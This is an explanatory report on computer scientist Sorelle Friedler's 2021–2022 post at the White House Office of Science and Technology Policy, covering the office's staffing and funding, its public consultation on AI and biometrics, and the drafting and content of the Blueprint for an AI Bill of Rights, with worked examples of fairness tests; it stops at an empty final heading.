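# Sorelle Friedler at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2021–2022

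## The office, the post and what Friedler brought to it

Sorelle Friedler is a computer scientist at Haverford College, a liberal arts college in Pennsylvania, who studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people fairly. From July 2021 to December 2022 she worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as assistant director for data and democracy. She co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (the Blueprint), a non-binding document that sets out five protections, which OSTP published on October 4, 2022.

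### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the White House's earlier science advisory bodies. The office advises the president on science and technology, coordinates federal agencies' work in those fields and deals with outside groups such as universities, companies and civil society organizations. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, an overview for Congress, describes its role in the yearly budget. OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) jointly set the administration's research priorities. OSTP then advises agencies as they draw up their requests and helps OMB review the results. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final decisions.

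OSTP therefore relies mostly on persuasion, helped by its position in the White House. It cannot make regulations, fine companies or order them to change their products. It can publish general policy frameworks for agencies to follow when they write their own rules, and Blevins gives the Blueprint as an example.

An OSTP document has more effect where agencies already control the funding. Thomas (2023) reported in *Alondra Nelson Leaving OSTP* that the office released a memorandum in 2022 requiring free access, on publication, to articles from federally funded research. Agencies can enforce this requirement because they award the grants, but OSTP had no similar means of enforcement against a private firm selling hiring software.

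### A new division and three directors

Presidents can arrange the office largely as they like. Under President Trump it had three divisions, for science, technology and national security. Under President Biden it had six, including a new one, Science and Society. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was its first head. The White House (2022) listed her early work there as protecting scientific integrity in government, widening participation in science and engineering, strengthening research infrastructure and securing fair access to new technologies.

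This division shared AI work with the Chief Technology Officer's team, which housed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office and was responsible for setting clear policies on public and private uses of technology. But Biden had still not nominated a Chief Technology Officer when Friedler left.

Eric Lander, a geneticist, was the director when Friedler arrived. He resigned in February 2022 after reports that he had verbally abused staff. On February 16 the White House (2022) announced that Nelson would "perform the duties of director" and that Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, would be the president's science adviser. The Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar as director on September 22, and she took over in early October, just before the Blueprint came out. Nelson left OSTP in February 2023.

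Friedler served under three heads of office in eighteen months, with Nelson above her throughout in one role or another. That continuity probably helped the Blueprint. Nelson, whose division was writing it, also ran the whole office for most of 2022, and the White House had already named a "people's Bill of Rights for automated technologies" among OSTP's priorities that February.

### The post

In her CV, Friedler (2025) dates her service from July 2021 to December 2022. According to Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, she took leave from Haverford to serve and was the first person to hold the title. *Sorelle Friedler ’04 Joins White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a notice from Swarthmore College, where she earned her first degree, describes the title as the first in OSTP's history to focus specifically on data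 and democracy.

An assistant director at OSTP is less senior than the title suggests. A staff list from OSTP (2023) has more than thirty of them, with subjects ranging from nanotechnology to polar sciences. Each assistant director looked after a subject, and the divisions had their own heads.

It is harder to establish what the subject covered. When Haverford announced the appointment, Friedler said she was interested in the harms that algorithms can do once they are part of social life, and in how to audit for and prevent them. She hoped to "inform policy on these topics", but this describes her research agenda more than her job. A speaker biography that SIIA, a software industry association, published while she was in office gives her title and research but no duties. The nearest thing to a list of duties comes from the appointment of her successor, Alan Mislove, a Northeastern University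 computer scientist who audits algorithms. Stening (2023), in *Northeastern professor headed to White House’s Office of Science Technology Policy*, described his field as automated systems and practices related to technology, data and privacy. Friedler's was probably similar, although OSTP could have changed the job after the Blueprint was published.

There is little evidence that Friedler had a wider role in the government's handling of statistics and records, though "Data" in the title might suggest one. The White House reports listed on her CV are the Blueprint, an essay introducing it that she wrote with Nelson and their colleague Ami Fields-Meyer, and the fact sheet issued the same day. Data & Society's *Sorelle Friedler*, a biography from a research institute where she has been a fellow, mentions only the Blueprint. Tech Policy Press' *Sorelle Friedler* adds that she "contributed to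 policy governing the federal use of AI", without naming a document. None of these sources mentions a part in OSTP's other work on data, but she may have had one, since White House staff do plenty of uncredited work.

### Venkatasubramanian and Mislove

Friedler's closest counterpart was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and her long-standing co-author. His title was assistant director for science and justice, according to Brown University's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*. He arrived in May 2021, two months before her, and his fifteen-month appointment ended on August 15, 2022, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* (2022) reported. They overlapped for about thirteen months. Friedler was still at the office when the Blueprint appeared, seven weeks after he left.

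Venkatasubramanian also worked on misinformation. Foundation for Freedom Online's *Whole of Society* names him as a co-chair of a federal working group on "information integrity" from December 2021. The foundation is a hostile source that regards the whole effort as censorship, but the group's existence is not in doubt. Bernard (2023), in *Inside the White House Roadmap for Information Integrity Research*, described the plan for research funding that the group published on December 30, 2022, months after Venkatasubramanian had left.

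Friedler was the first to hold the post. Mislove, also an academic on loan to OSTP, took it up in January 2023 on a one-year appointment, and OSTP still listed him in it that October. Burgan, a reporter for the technology news site MeriTalk, noted that OSTP hired the law professor Rebecca Wexler in the same month as an adviser on data and justice.

### The research she brought

Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had worked together since at least 2014. They wrote their best-known early paper, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), with John Moeller, Carlos Scheidegger and Michael Feldman, who was then a Haverford undergraduate.

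In American discrimination law, a rule has a disparate impact if it produces a much worse outcome for a group without mentioning that group. A minimum height for a job, for example, can have a disparate impact on women. An employer with such a rule may have to show that the job requires it.

Federal agencies have a rough test for "much worse", known as the four-fifths rule. It compares the share of applicants selected from each group. If the lower share divided by the higher is below 0.8, that counts as evidence of disparate impact. For example, if an employer selects 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. The employer would have to select 48 people from group A to reach 0.8, with group B's number unchanged.

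Friedler and her co-authors asked whether anyone could detect this danger in the data alone, before a hiring algorithm had made any decisions. Deleting the column for race or sex is not enough, because other columns, such as postcode or school, can reveal a person's group. They therefore turned the legal test into a prediction problem by measuring how well a program could guess each person's group from the remaining data.

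The example shows why the two are connected. Someone who saw only the employer's decisions could guess "B" for everyone selected and "A" for everyone rejected. They would be wrong for 30 of the 100 people in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B, an average error of 35%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The decisions therefore reveal information about the group, and if the employer based them only on the remaining data, those data must reveal it too.

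In general, let β be the share selected from the worse-off group. If the ratio is 0.8 or lower, the share selected from the other group is at least β / 0.8, or 1.25β. The average error of the guess is then at most

½ × (β + 1 − 1.25β) = ½ − β/8.

For β = 0.3 that is 46.25%. Therefore, if no method can guess the group from the data with an error that low, no algorithm that relies on those data can select 30% of the worse-off group and still fail the four-fifths rule. This is the "certifying" in the title. In practice an auditor can only try good prediction methods, so the certificate's reliability depends on the best method tried.

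The "removing" part adjusts the scores in the data until both groups have the same distribution, while keeping everyone's rank within their own group. A woman who scores higher than 95% of women then gets the same number as a man who scores higher than 95% of men. The adjusted data may predict performance less well, and a court could see changing scores by group as unequal treatment in itself. The method also allows partial repair, so the user can decide how much accuracy to give up.

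In 2016 Friedler, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Ifeoma Ajunwa presented a version of this work for lawyers at Yale Law School. Friedler's later papers moved further from pure statistics. A 2018 paper examined feedback loops in predictive policing, in which software sends officers to a neighborhood, the officers record more crime there, and the software uses the new records to send more officers. A 2019 paper examined what goes wrong when computer scientists define fairness without regard to the institution around the software. She also co-founded the field's main conference, now called the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. When OSTP hired Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, they already shared a vocabulary, had written several papers together and had shared a $953,432 grant from the National Science Foundation.

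### Outside money

OSTP's own budget pays for only a small part of its staff. Blevins and Roan (2023), in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, compared the 26 full-time-equivalent posts that the office reported for the 2022 fiscal year with the 136 names on its staff list of October 20, 2022. The comparison is rough because full-time equivalents measure hours rather than people, but the second figure is more than five times the first. In *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden’s embattled science office* (Bravender and Brugger, 2022), a former OSTP official said that without more funded posts the office was "begging and borrowing" for expertise.

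It borrows in three main ways:

- Detailees are civil servants on loan from other agencies, which usually go on paying them.
- Fellows are scientists who come for a year or so, often on money from academic societies or foundations.
- People on IPA assignments, named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, come from universities, state and local governments, nonprofits and similar bodies. OSTP, the home institution or both can pay them. Companies cannot lend staff this way.

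Earlier administrations also relied on borrowed staff, who made up more than half of OSTP under George W. Bush and Trump and about two-thirds under Clinton and Obama.

Friedler's CV lists two grants for 2021–2022, totaling $374,000, under the title "OSTP Data and Democracy Support": $185,000 from the Ford Foundation and $189,000 from the MacArthur Foundation. The CV does not state what the money was for, so it is unclear whether the foundations paid her salary. It is also unclear whether she held an IPA assignment, because the CV does not give the terms on which OSTP took her on and Haverford's announcement mentions only a leave of absence.

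These assignments became a political issue shortly after she left. On January 10, 2023, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Prabhakar about staff whose salaries came through the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit. Citing reports in Politico, Grassley (2023) objected that some of the federation's money came from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had large investments in technology companies, including several in AI. One adviser was reportedly paid this way for six weeks before becoming OSTP's acting chief of staff. Grassley did not mention Friedler, Ford or MacArthur.

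Grassley asked for a list of everyone who had worked at OSTP on an IPA assignment under Biden, with their titles and duties. A full answer would have shown whether Friedler was one of them. He set a deadline of January 24, but his office had not received the information by February 6, according to Blevins.

Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture, had defended the practice before the letter. Its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), a reply to Politico, pointed out that OSTP's founding statute urges the director to use the personnel of private organizations with their consent. It added that pooled philanthropic money had helped staff federal agencies for more than 25 years, that Schmidt Futures was one of 20 contributors to the federation's fund, and that it had no control over appointments or policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,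 had also found in January 2022 that IPA assignments help agencies fill gaps in technical skills, though it wanted better data and oversight.

The defense is strong on legality, but Grassley's complaint was about conflicts of interest, which a lawful arrangement can still create. Schmidt Futures said it had no influence, but it is an interested party. Its claim could be checked if OSTP published who paid whom and for what work, as Grassley had asked.

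## How OSTP gathered the public's views

Friedler had been at OSTP for about three months when the office announced the project that became the Blueprint. On October 8, 2021, the technology magazine WIRED ran an op-ed by Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, and Alondra Nelson. Americans had adopted the first Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, Lander and Nelson (2021) wrote in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, and now they needed one to guard against powerful technologies. They suggested four rights as a start:

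- to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects your civil rights and liberties;
- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy and bias;
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, at work and in the community;
- to have meaningful recourse if an algorithm harms you.

They also suggested ways to protect these rights, such as having the federal government refuse to buy products that violate them. They invited readers to email OSTP with their views. The office also held public panels and two listening sessions, met privately with dozens of organizations, and issued a request for information (RFI), a formal published call for written comments.

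### Six panels in nine days

OSTP held six online panels in November 2021, each with a different outside partner. The table combines the schedule in OSTP's *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights* (2021) with the summaries in *Listening to the American People*, an appendix to the Blueprint.

| Date | Subject | Co-host | A point that panelists raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 15 | Consumer rights | German Marshall Fund | Strict transparency rules in smart-city projects gave more voice to people with little power |
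| November 16 | Criminal justice | Electronic Privacy Information Center | People tend to defer to automated systems that may be wrong |
| November 17 | Equal opportunities and civil justice | Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies | Criminal justice data and past evictions can shut people out of housing |
| November 18 | AI and democratic values | Mozilla Foundation | Designers should consult the communities that a system affects |
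| November 18 | Social welfare | New America | Agencies can save themselves work by shifting it onto people who claim benefits |
| November 23 | Healthcare | Center for American Progress | The use of race in medicine can build past discrimination into new tools |

Most of the 32 panelists were academics, other researchers or advocates. About one in six worked for a technology company or trade association, including the heads of the hiring-software company pymetrics and the identity-checking company ID.me. Few appeared mainly as people subject to an automated system, the clearest example being Fabian Rogers, who represented a tenants' association.

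OSTP's summaries mostly attribute opinions to "various panelists" and soften some of them. According to the healthcare summary, some panelists spoke about how the use of race in medicine perpetuates harm. The Center for American Progress, which co-hosted the event, gave a blunter account, quoting David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine, as saying that doctors should stop using race in diagnostic and treatment algorithms.

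### The request for comments on biometrics

OSTP's only formal call for written comments was about biometrics, technologies that measure people's bodies or behavior. Lander and Nelson said they were starting there because these tools were spreading and changing quickly, and because companies had begun using them to infer emotions and intentions as well as to identify people.

OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021) set out six topics: current uses, scientific validation, security, harms, benefits and governance. Anyone could email a response of up to ten pages by January 15, 2022. Suresh Venkatasubramanian was the contact for questions.

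OSTP asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, to summarize the answers. *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information* (Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues, 2022) counted 130 submissions totaling more than 1,000 pages. Industry sent 47, nonprofits 38 and academics 26. Another 12 came from people with no affiliation, six from government bodies and one from a labor union.

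Respondents from every sector wanted companies and agencies to obtain informed consent before collecting biometric data. They disagreed about how well the technology works, even when they cited the same tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some pointed out that the best facial recognition algorithms were up to 99.97% accurate, with negligible differences between demographic groups, while others noted that the worst did far less well on Black, Asian and Native American faces, and on women, children and the elderly. Both can be right, since a buyer might get either kind of algorithm.

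Respondents disagreed more about remedies. Some wanted to ban all police use of biometrics, or all attempts to read emotions. Others argued that bans stifle innovation and hinder sensible regulation. One proposal was for the government to give companies its data to train their algorithms.

The synopsis covers the range of opinion well but gives little indication of how common each view was. Olszewski and colleagues took every claim at face value, did not attribute opinions to particular respondents and mostly wrote "many" or "several" instead of giving numbers. Finding out how much support a proposal had requires reading the submissions, which OSTP posted online.

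### The quarrel over the definition

For the RFI, OSTP defined biometric information as "any measurements or derived data" of a person's physical or behavioral characteristics. It was especially interested in systems using this information to recognize people or infer their mental or emotional state.

MITRE (2022), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, objected to this definition. Its contact for the response, Duane Blackburn, had coordinated federal work on biometrics during eight years at OSTP. Years earlier, a White House science council had adopted a glossary that limited "biometrics" to identifying people, and had told agencies to use it. International standards had followed. MITRE argued that OSTP was now mixing identification with inferring emotions, and sometimes with medical data. These technologies have different histories, uses and risks, so a policy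 that lumped them together would probably be wrong about some of them.

The other respondents split in a similar way, according to *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?*, a briefing from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. Many companies and trade groups wanted to reserve the word "biometric" for identification, as most state privacy laws do. They worried that broad rules would cover harmless tools, such as a camera that detects a face to focus on it. Many academics and advocates replied that a system can do harm without identifying anyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, gave the example of software that diagnoses autism from facial expressions. The software may miss autism in girls and people of color because the usual benchmark is how it presents in white people raised as boys.

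Venkatasubramanian defended OSTP's choice after he left. In an interview in Hendrix (2022), *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, he said that people fight over such definitions because they have a stake in them. He thought the government should ask "who's being affected and who's hurting", not what the technology is called. The Blueprint later took the same approach to automated systems in general.

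His argument is a good reason for a broad inquiry. Under MITRE's definition, OSTP would have heard much less about emotion-reading software, which respondents consistently described as lacking a reliable scientific basis. But MITRE had a point about what should happen next. Each use needs its own evidence, because an error rate for matching faces doesn't show whether software can detect stress. OSTP had gone some way toward this by listing recognition and inference separately, and a broad definition still allows separate rules.

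### Listening sessions and private meetings

OSTP held two online listening sessions on biometrics, on the afternoon of November 18 and the evening of November 29, 2021. Anyone could register, and speakers had two minutes at a time. At the first, Ridhi Shetty spoke for the Center for Democracy and Technology about the harm to disabled people (*Comments from CDT's Ridhi Shetty to OSTP Listening Session on Biometric Technologies*, 2021). Another speaker described ride-share drivers who could not log in to work because the app failed to recognize their faces in dim light.

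OSTP said "upwards of 300" people attended the two sessions, while Olszewski and colleagues counted 225, of whom 53 spoke. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since the institute's staff ran the sessions and broke the total down by sector. OSTP may have counted registrations, or double-counted people who came to both sessions.

The private meetings are harder to assess because OSTP gave no dates, attendees or minutes, and said only some of the meetings were specifically about the Blueprint. It did list more than 50 participants, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center. Venkatasubramanian remembered "an amazing group of high school kids" who were campaigning on these issues. He did not name them, but they were probably from Encode Justice, a youth organization on the list.

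### Friedler's part in the consultation

No published document shows that Friedler attended a particular panel, listening session or private meeting during the consultation. OSTP named the panelists and all six moderators, who were federal officials from outside the office, and she was not among them. She could still have given opening or closing remarks, because OSTP's list seems to leave out people who did only that. It omits the chief executive of the Center for American Progress, for example, whom the center quoted in its account of the healthcare panel.

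The staff named in other sources are Friedler's colleagues. Venkatasubramanian was the contact for the RFI, and Nikhil Marda of OSTP was the contact on the institute's report. Hendrix said in his interview that Venkatasubramanian moderated some of the discussions. He cannot have meant the six panels, so he may have meant the listening sessions or private meetings. OSTP did not publish a list of the staff who attended those.

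Friedler's role is better documented after the Blueprint's publication. On December 5, 2022, she presented it at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The transcript, *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), describes her job more fully than the announcements of her appointment. Nicol Turner Lee, who chaired the event, introduced her as the person who "develops and leads" policy on AI and automated systems where it concerns society, equity and democratic values, including the Blueprint. Someone with that job would normally take part in the consultation. But Turner Lee was describing Friedler's job in December 2022, almost four months after Venkatasubramanian had left, and Friedler may have had less responsibility for the project a year earlier.

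Friedler also told the audience that "we" had continued to meet companies since October to hear about their practices. She was speaking for the office, so her remark does not show which of those meetings she attended.

### What reached the published text

The best-documented link between the consultation and the Blueprint comes from Friedler, one of the Blueprint's writers. At Brookings, she said that businesses, engineers and policymakers had told OSTP they needed resources to help them create new protections. "We took that feedback to heart," she said, and she presented the technical companion, the longer part of the document, as the result. She did not say which session or submission the feedback came from.

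The panels may also have led OSTP to include a way to opt out of automated systems, though this is an inference from the timing and wording. Lander and Nelson's four suggested rights included recourse after a harm, but not a choice to avoid the automated system. Speakers at the panels on civil justice and social welfare asked for a way to opt out and deal with a person instead, and the Blueprint's fifth protection provides for this "where appropriate". OSTP did not credit the panels with the idea, and its staff could have found it elsewhere. The Universal Guidelines for AI, an earlier set of principles endorsed by hundreds of experts, already called for human determination.

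In other places the consultation seems to have confirmed what OSTP already thought. In *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*, given at the launch after what she called "a year of deep engagement with the American people", Nelson (2022) listed people harmed by automated systems: patients who missed out on organ transplants, women rejected by hiring software, people arrested after a false facial recognition match and students wrongly accused of cheating. Before the consultation began, she and Lander had written about the first three in their op-ed and had asked whether webcams should monitor students during online exams. The examples are therefore weak evidence that the consultation influenced OSTP, though they don't prove that OSTP ignored what it heard, since the public may simply have agreed.

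### Who was missing

Ordinary members of the public took little part. Only 25 of the 225 people at the listening sessions registered as private citizens, and four of them spoke. Industry sent the most people, 71, but advocacy groups supplied 28 of the 53 speakers. The Teamsters were the only labor union to answer the RFI. OSTP had invited tribal governments by name, but none appears on its list of respondents.

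The format partly explains this. All six panels took place on weekdays during working hours in Washington, though OSTP posted recordings. An organization with policy staff can write a ten-page submission more easily than a warehouse worker can. The formal request and the listening sessions were also limited to biometrics, though someone rejected by a tenant-screening program could email OSTP or put a question to a panel.

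Advocates who dealt with OSTP viewed its efforts more favorably. Jerome Greco, who supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, said at Brookings that he appreciated its outreach to stakeholders and communities, which he thought others in the field rarely did well enough. His praise is more credible because he freely criticized other parts of the Blueprint, but his employer was on OSTP's list of private meetings, so he was judging the process from the inside. Turner Lee closed the same event by asking how to bring people with direct experience of these harms into the conversation.

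The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, was concerned about delay and wrote to Nelson on May 18, 2022, urging her to move the project forward. CAIDP's *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022) reproduces the letter. Nelson had recently said that the document would be out within weeks. CAIDP thanked her for the public outreach and asked for concrete principles without qualifiers, built on earlier frameworks and acceptable to both parties. Encode Justice and 14 other organizations endorsed the campaign.

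By then OSTP had had the written comments for four months and the institute's synopsis since about March, so a lack of public input probably did not cause the delay. Venkatasubramanian later said it took time to make sure everyone in the government was comfortable with the text. That autumn CAIDP drafted a second letter, to OSTP's new director, Arati Prabhakar, complaining that the office had gone silent. CAIDP was still collecting signatures when the Blueprint came out.

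## Drafting the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

While outside groups complained that OSTP had gone silent, its staff were discussing the draft with federal agencies. In October 2022 Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that "a whole team of us" had worked on the Blueprint and that agencies had talked to OSTP constantly during the drafting. The staff often tested ideas from the draft on problems that agencies were facing, to see whether the advice made sense in those cases. He called this "a bit of dogfooding", a Google term for using your own product before releasing it.

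OSTP's staff needed the agencies' help because they had to understand what each agency could do before giving it usable advice. In hiring, for example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces discrimination law against employers. But Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow who took part in the same interview, pointed out that the commission cannot act against the companies that sell employers hiring software. An office in the Department of Labor can issue guidelines to any company with a federal contract. OSTP's staff could not simply call a regulator, because the office's rules required lawyers to be present.

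Some early reactions inside the government were hostile. Venkatasubramanian recalled people asking why OSTP was being so negative about technology. He compared the Blueprint's protections to seat belts, which let people drive faster in safety without making cars worse.

He said that getting the rest of the government comfortable with the text had taken time, but he did not describe a formal clearance procedure or name an agency that had asked for a change. His account therefore does not show which sentences OSTP wanted and which it accepted to get the document published. OSTP released the Blueprint on October 4, 2022.

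### The evidence for Friedler's authorship

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) names the office as publisher and lists no individual authors. The best evidence from the time of who drafted it is an announcement, also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) published the same day. Ami Fields-Meyer was chief of staff of the Science and Society division.

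The plainest statement of Friedler's role came three years later, in a law article about federal rules on AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes her in a note as an author of the AI Bill of Rights, and it calls the three people who signed the announcement the Blueprint's "writers". This is Friedler's own account, but Nelson, who knew who had done the work, also signed the announcement on the White House website.

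The three signatures are not a full list of authors. Venkatasubramanian had left by then, but Hendrix introduced him as someone who "had a hand in writing it". The Blueprint, the announcement and the law article do not identify who wrote which parts of the text.

Some passages closely resemble Friedler's research. One describes the feedback loop in predictive policing, the subject of her 2018 paper. Another is a recommendation that developers check whether their data reveal people's race or sex, which her 2015 paper also addressed. However, Venkatasubramanian co-wrote the 2015 paper, and such ideas were common in the field by 2022, so the resemblance does not show who drafted these passages.

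The Blueprint's appendix lists who gave the welcome at each of the consultation's six panels. Friedler opened the panel on AI and democratic values with two representatives of the Mozilla Foundation. Venkatasubramanian opened two others.

### The five protections

In short, the protections are:

- **Safe and effective systems:** automated systems should work, and should not put people in danger.
- **Algorithmic discrimination protections:** they should not disfavor people unjustifiably because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected trait.
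- **Data privacy:** they should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation:** people should know when a system is in use and why it produced a result that affects them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback:** people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix mistakes.

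The Blueprint's five principles were not new, and Friedler said at Brookings in December 2022 that OSTP was "in no way" claiming to break new ground with them. She and Selbst later roughly matched the five to themes that appeared in more than half of 84 sets of AI principles that researchers had compared in 2019.

OSTP mainly added detail, in a technical companion that takes up most of the document's 73 pages. For each protection, the companion explains the problem, sets out what people should expect of a system, and gives examples of laws or practices that already partly meet those expectations. Friedler described the expectations as "a sort of checklist for action" that policymakers could use to write rules and engineers could use to design products.

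### Which systems count

OSTP used a two-part test to decide which systems the protections should cover. Under the first part, a system must be automated. The definition includes any software or process that uses computation to make or aid decisions, carry out policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. It excludes background infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage.

Second, could the system meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services? OSTP explained these terms as follows:

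- Rights means civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, including free speech, voting and freedom from unlawful surveillance.
- Opportunities means equal chances in education, housing, credit, employment and similar programs.
- Critical resources or services include healthcare, financial services, safety and government benefits.

A spreadsheet that ranks applicants for public housing would pass both parts of the test, while an advanced program that suggests chess moves would normally fail the second.

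The test doesn't depend on a definition of AI. OSTP said it avoided one because the technology changes quickly and simpler tools can do the same harm. Venkatasubramanian added that people bend definitions to suit themselves, a reason he had also given for the broad definition of biometrics. He said logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, "could be AI" to someone selling it and something else to an agency that would rather not report it. Engler agreed that many important models, such as those for approving mortgages, are so simple that some people don't consider them AI. He noted that the European Union had argued over a definition for more than a year.

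One drawback of this approach is that it moves the argument from the meaning of "AI" to the meaning of "meaningfully", which OSTP did not define. The test is also very broad. OSTP's examples range from tenant screening to electrical grid controls, and the same safeguards can hardly suit both. OSTP asked only that the safeguards be proportionate to the risk, which is reasonable but hard to enforce.

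Binding rules needed a more precise definition. OMB's 2024 instructions for federal agencies used a definition of AI from an act of Congress. But, as Friedler and Selbst point out, OMB added that no system was too simple to count as AI. This addressed much of Venkatasubramanian's concern.

### Harm to communities

The scope test covers effects on communities as well as individuals. To explain this, Friedler said at Brookings that people who are "not really part of the data set" end up being part of it anyway. A social network company can learn about someone who has never joined from what their friends share, and others can draw similar conclusions from where a person lives.

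The example shows a weakness in privacy rules that rely on consent. A person who never signed up cannot refuse permission, and friends who agreed to share their own data had no authority to agree for anyone else. OSTP therefore asked developers to consider harm to people who do not use a system but may be affected by its inferences.

Friedler's other reason was that some harms are easier to find by looking at a whole community. A woman rejected by a hiring program usually can't tell whether it treats women worse, because she sees only her own result. Someone who compares the results of several hundred applicants may be able to tell.

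OSTP was less clear about what to do next. Its definition of a community includes neighborhoods, families, online friendships, Tribes and people who share a trait, so no developer could test a system's effects on every community. OSTP also wanted redress for communities, but the most concrete remedy in the technical companion, an appeal to a human, is for individuals. In the companion, communities are mainly consulted before and during a system's use.

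### A hiring tool, step by step

One of OSTP's examples of discrimination is a hiring tool that learned from a company's existing employees, most of whom were men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Friedler also used this kind of tool as an example at Brookings. OSTP did not apply its expectations to this case, but they show what the company should have done.

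The equity assessment takes place at the design stage, before anyone builds or buys the tool. The company should examine its data, the history behind them and the groups that might lose out, including disabled people. In this case it would see at once that the tool learns to find people who resemble past employees, not necessarily people who would do the job well. OSTP warned developers not to assume that data are relevant just because they have correlated with an outcome in the past.

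The company should also look for proxies, details that stand in for a protected trait, as "women's" does for sex. OSTP suggested checking whether each attribute correlates with demographic information, and removing those that do. This would catch "women's", but it is a weaker check than the one in Friedler's 2015 paper, which used all the data together to guess a person's group. Suppose half the women and half the men play chess, and half of each play football. Knowing whether someone plays one of these doesn't help you guess their sex. But if every woman plays both or neither, and every man plays exactly one, you can tell anyone's sex by checking both.

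The company should test the tool for disparities before using it and keep testing afterward. OSTP asked for a broad set of measures, including parity between groups, performance for each group and calibration. The invented figures below show why one measure is not enough.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 80 | 40 |
| Applicants the tool recommends | 50 | 15 |
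| Qualified applicants it recommends | 40 | 12 |

Parity compares the shares of each group that the tool recommends, which are 25% of the men and 15% of the women. A performance measure might compare the shares of qualified people whom the tool finds, which are 50% of the qualified men and 30% of the qualified women. Both measures point to a problem. But one simple check of calibration compares the shares of recommended people who are qualified, and that share is 80% for both men and women. A company that ran only this check could declare the tool fair.

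The company would struggle to fill in the second and fourth rows because it rarely finds out how good the people it rejected would have been.

The body of the Blueprint sets no numerical threshold for disparity. In this example the ratio of the two shares is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, well below the four-fifths rule's cutoff of 0.8, but OSTP did not adopt that rule. Its approach is stricter in that it expects a company to record any disparity that disfavors a protected group and justify keeping the system in use, even if the ratio is 0.9. It is also looser, because no ratio counts as a failure. OSTP gave no guidance on telling a real disparity from chance, which matters to a small employer with 20 applicants. It intended the expectations as a starting point for sector-specific standards, which could supply the numbers.

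If the tests show a disparity that could lead to discrimination or meaningful harm, the company should reduce it. OSTP suggested changing the input data, or comparing several models and choosing the one with the least adverse impact. The company could, for example, train the tool on ratings of how well people did the job, after checking those ratings for bias. If no change reduces the disparity enough, the company should reconsider using the tool. OSTP did not say how much accuracy a company should give up to reduce a disparity, so two careful companies could make different choices.

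**Human fallback.** Applicants should know that the company uses the tool and be able to appeal to a person. They should also be able to opt out where people would reasonably expect to deal with a human. Because employment is one of OSTP's "sensitive domains", a person should consider any high-risk decision before it takes effect. Reviewers need training on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. If a reviewer overturns a rejection, the company should correct the decision throughout the system and try to prevent the error from recurring.

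Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society doubted at Brookings that a human reviewer solves much. He said that a judge who follows a computer's sentencing advice has an excuse if things go badly, while one who overrides it takes the blame. A recruiter would have much the same incentive to follow the machine. OSTP's safeguards ensure that an override counts once someone makes it, and the training may help. But OSTP did not ask employers to protect reviewers who disagree with the machine, a protection Greco thought essential.

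### Testing before harm

Friedler defended this approach as ordinary engineering. She had been a software engineer at Google before becoming an academic, and she told the Brookings audience that OSTP's perspective came from software practice and product safety. Companies already test their products and monitor them after release. OSTP wanted them also to test for disparities and plan how people could get help when a system goes wrong. The alternative was to wait for lawsuits, but Friedler said, "You want to put protections in place before harm occurs."

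Greco's work is a good argument for her position, although he was making a different point. Police may use facial recognition to find a suspect and then show that person's photograph to a witness. If the witness picks it out, prosecutors can rely on the witness and never present the computer's match as evidence. Greco then has no hearing at which to challenge the software, even if it was wrong. Courts can't correct errors that never come before them, so someone has to look for them earlier.

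The comparison with product safety has limits. Engineers usually agree on what counts as a crash or a broken login page, but they may disagree about which measure of fairness matters most, as the hiring figures show, and more testing won't settle that. Cars, one of OSTP's examples, also have a federal regulator that sets standards. Friedler acknowledged that some of the practices were "tricky to do well" and said companies were still learning from one another. OSTP conceded that companies used such safeguards "too rarely and unevenly".

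### The law-enforcement notice

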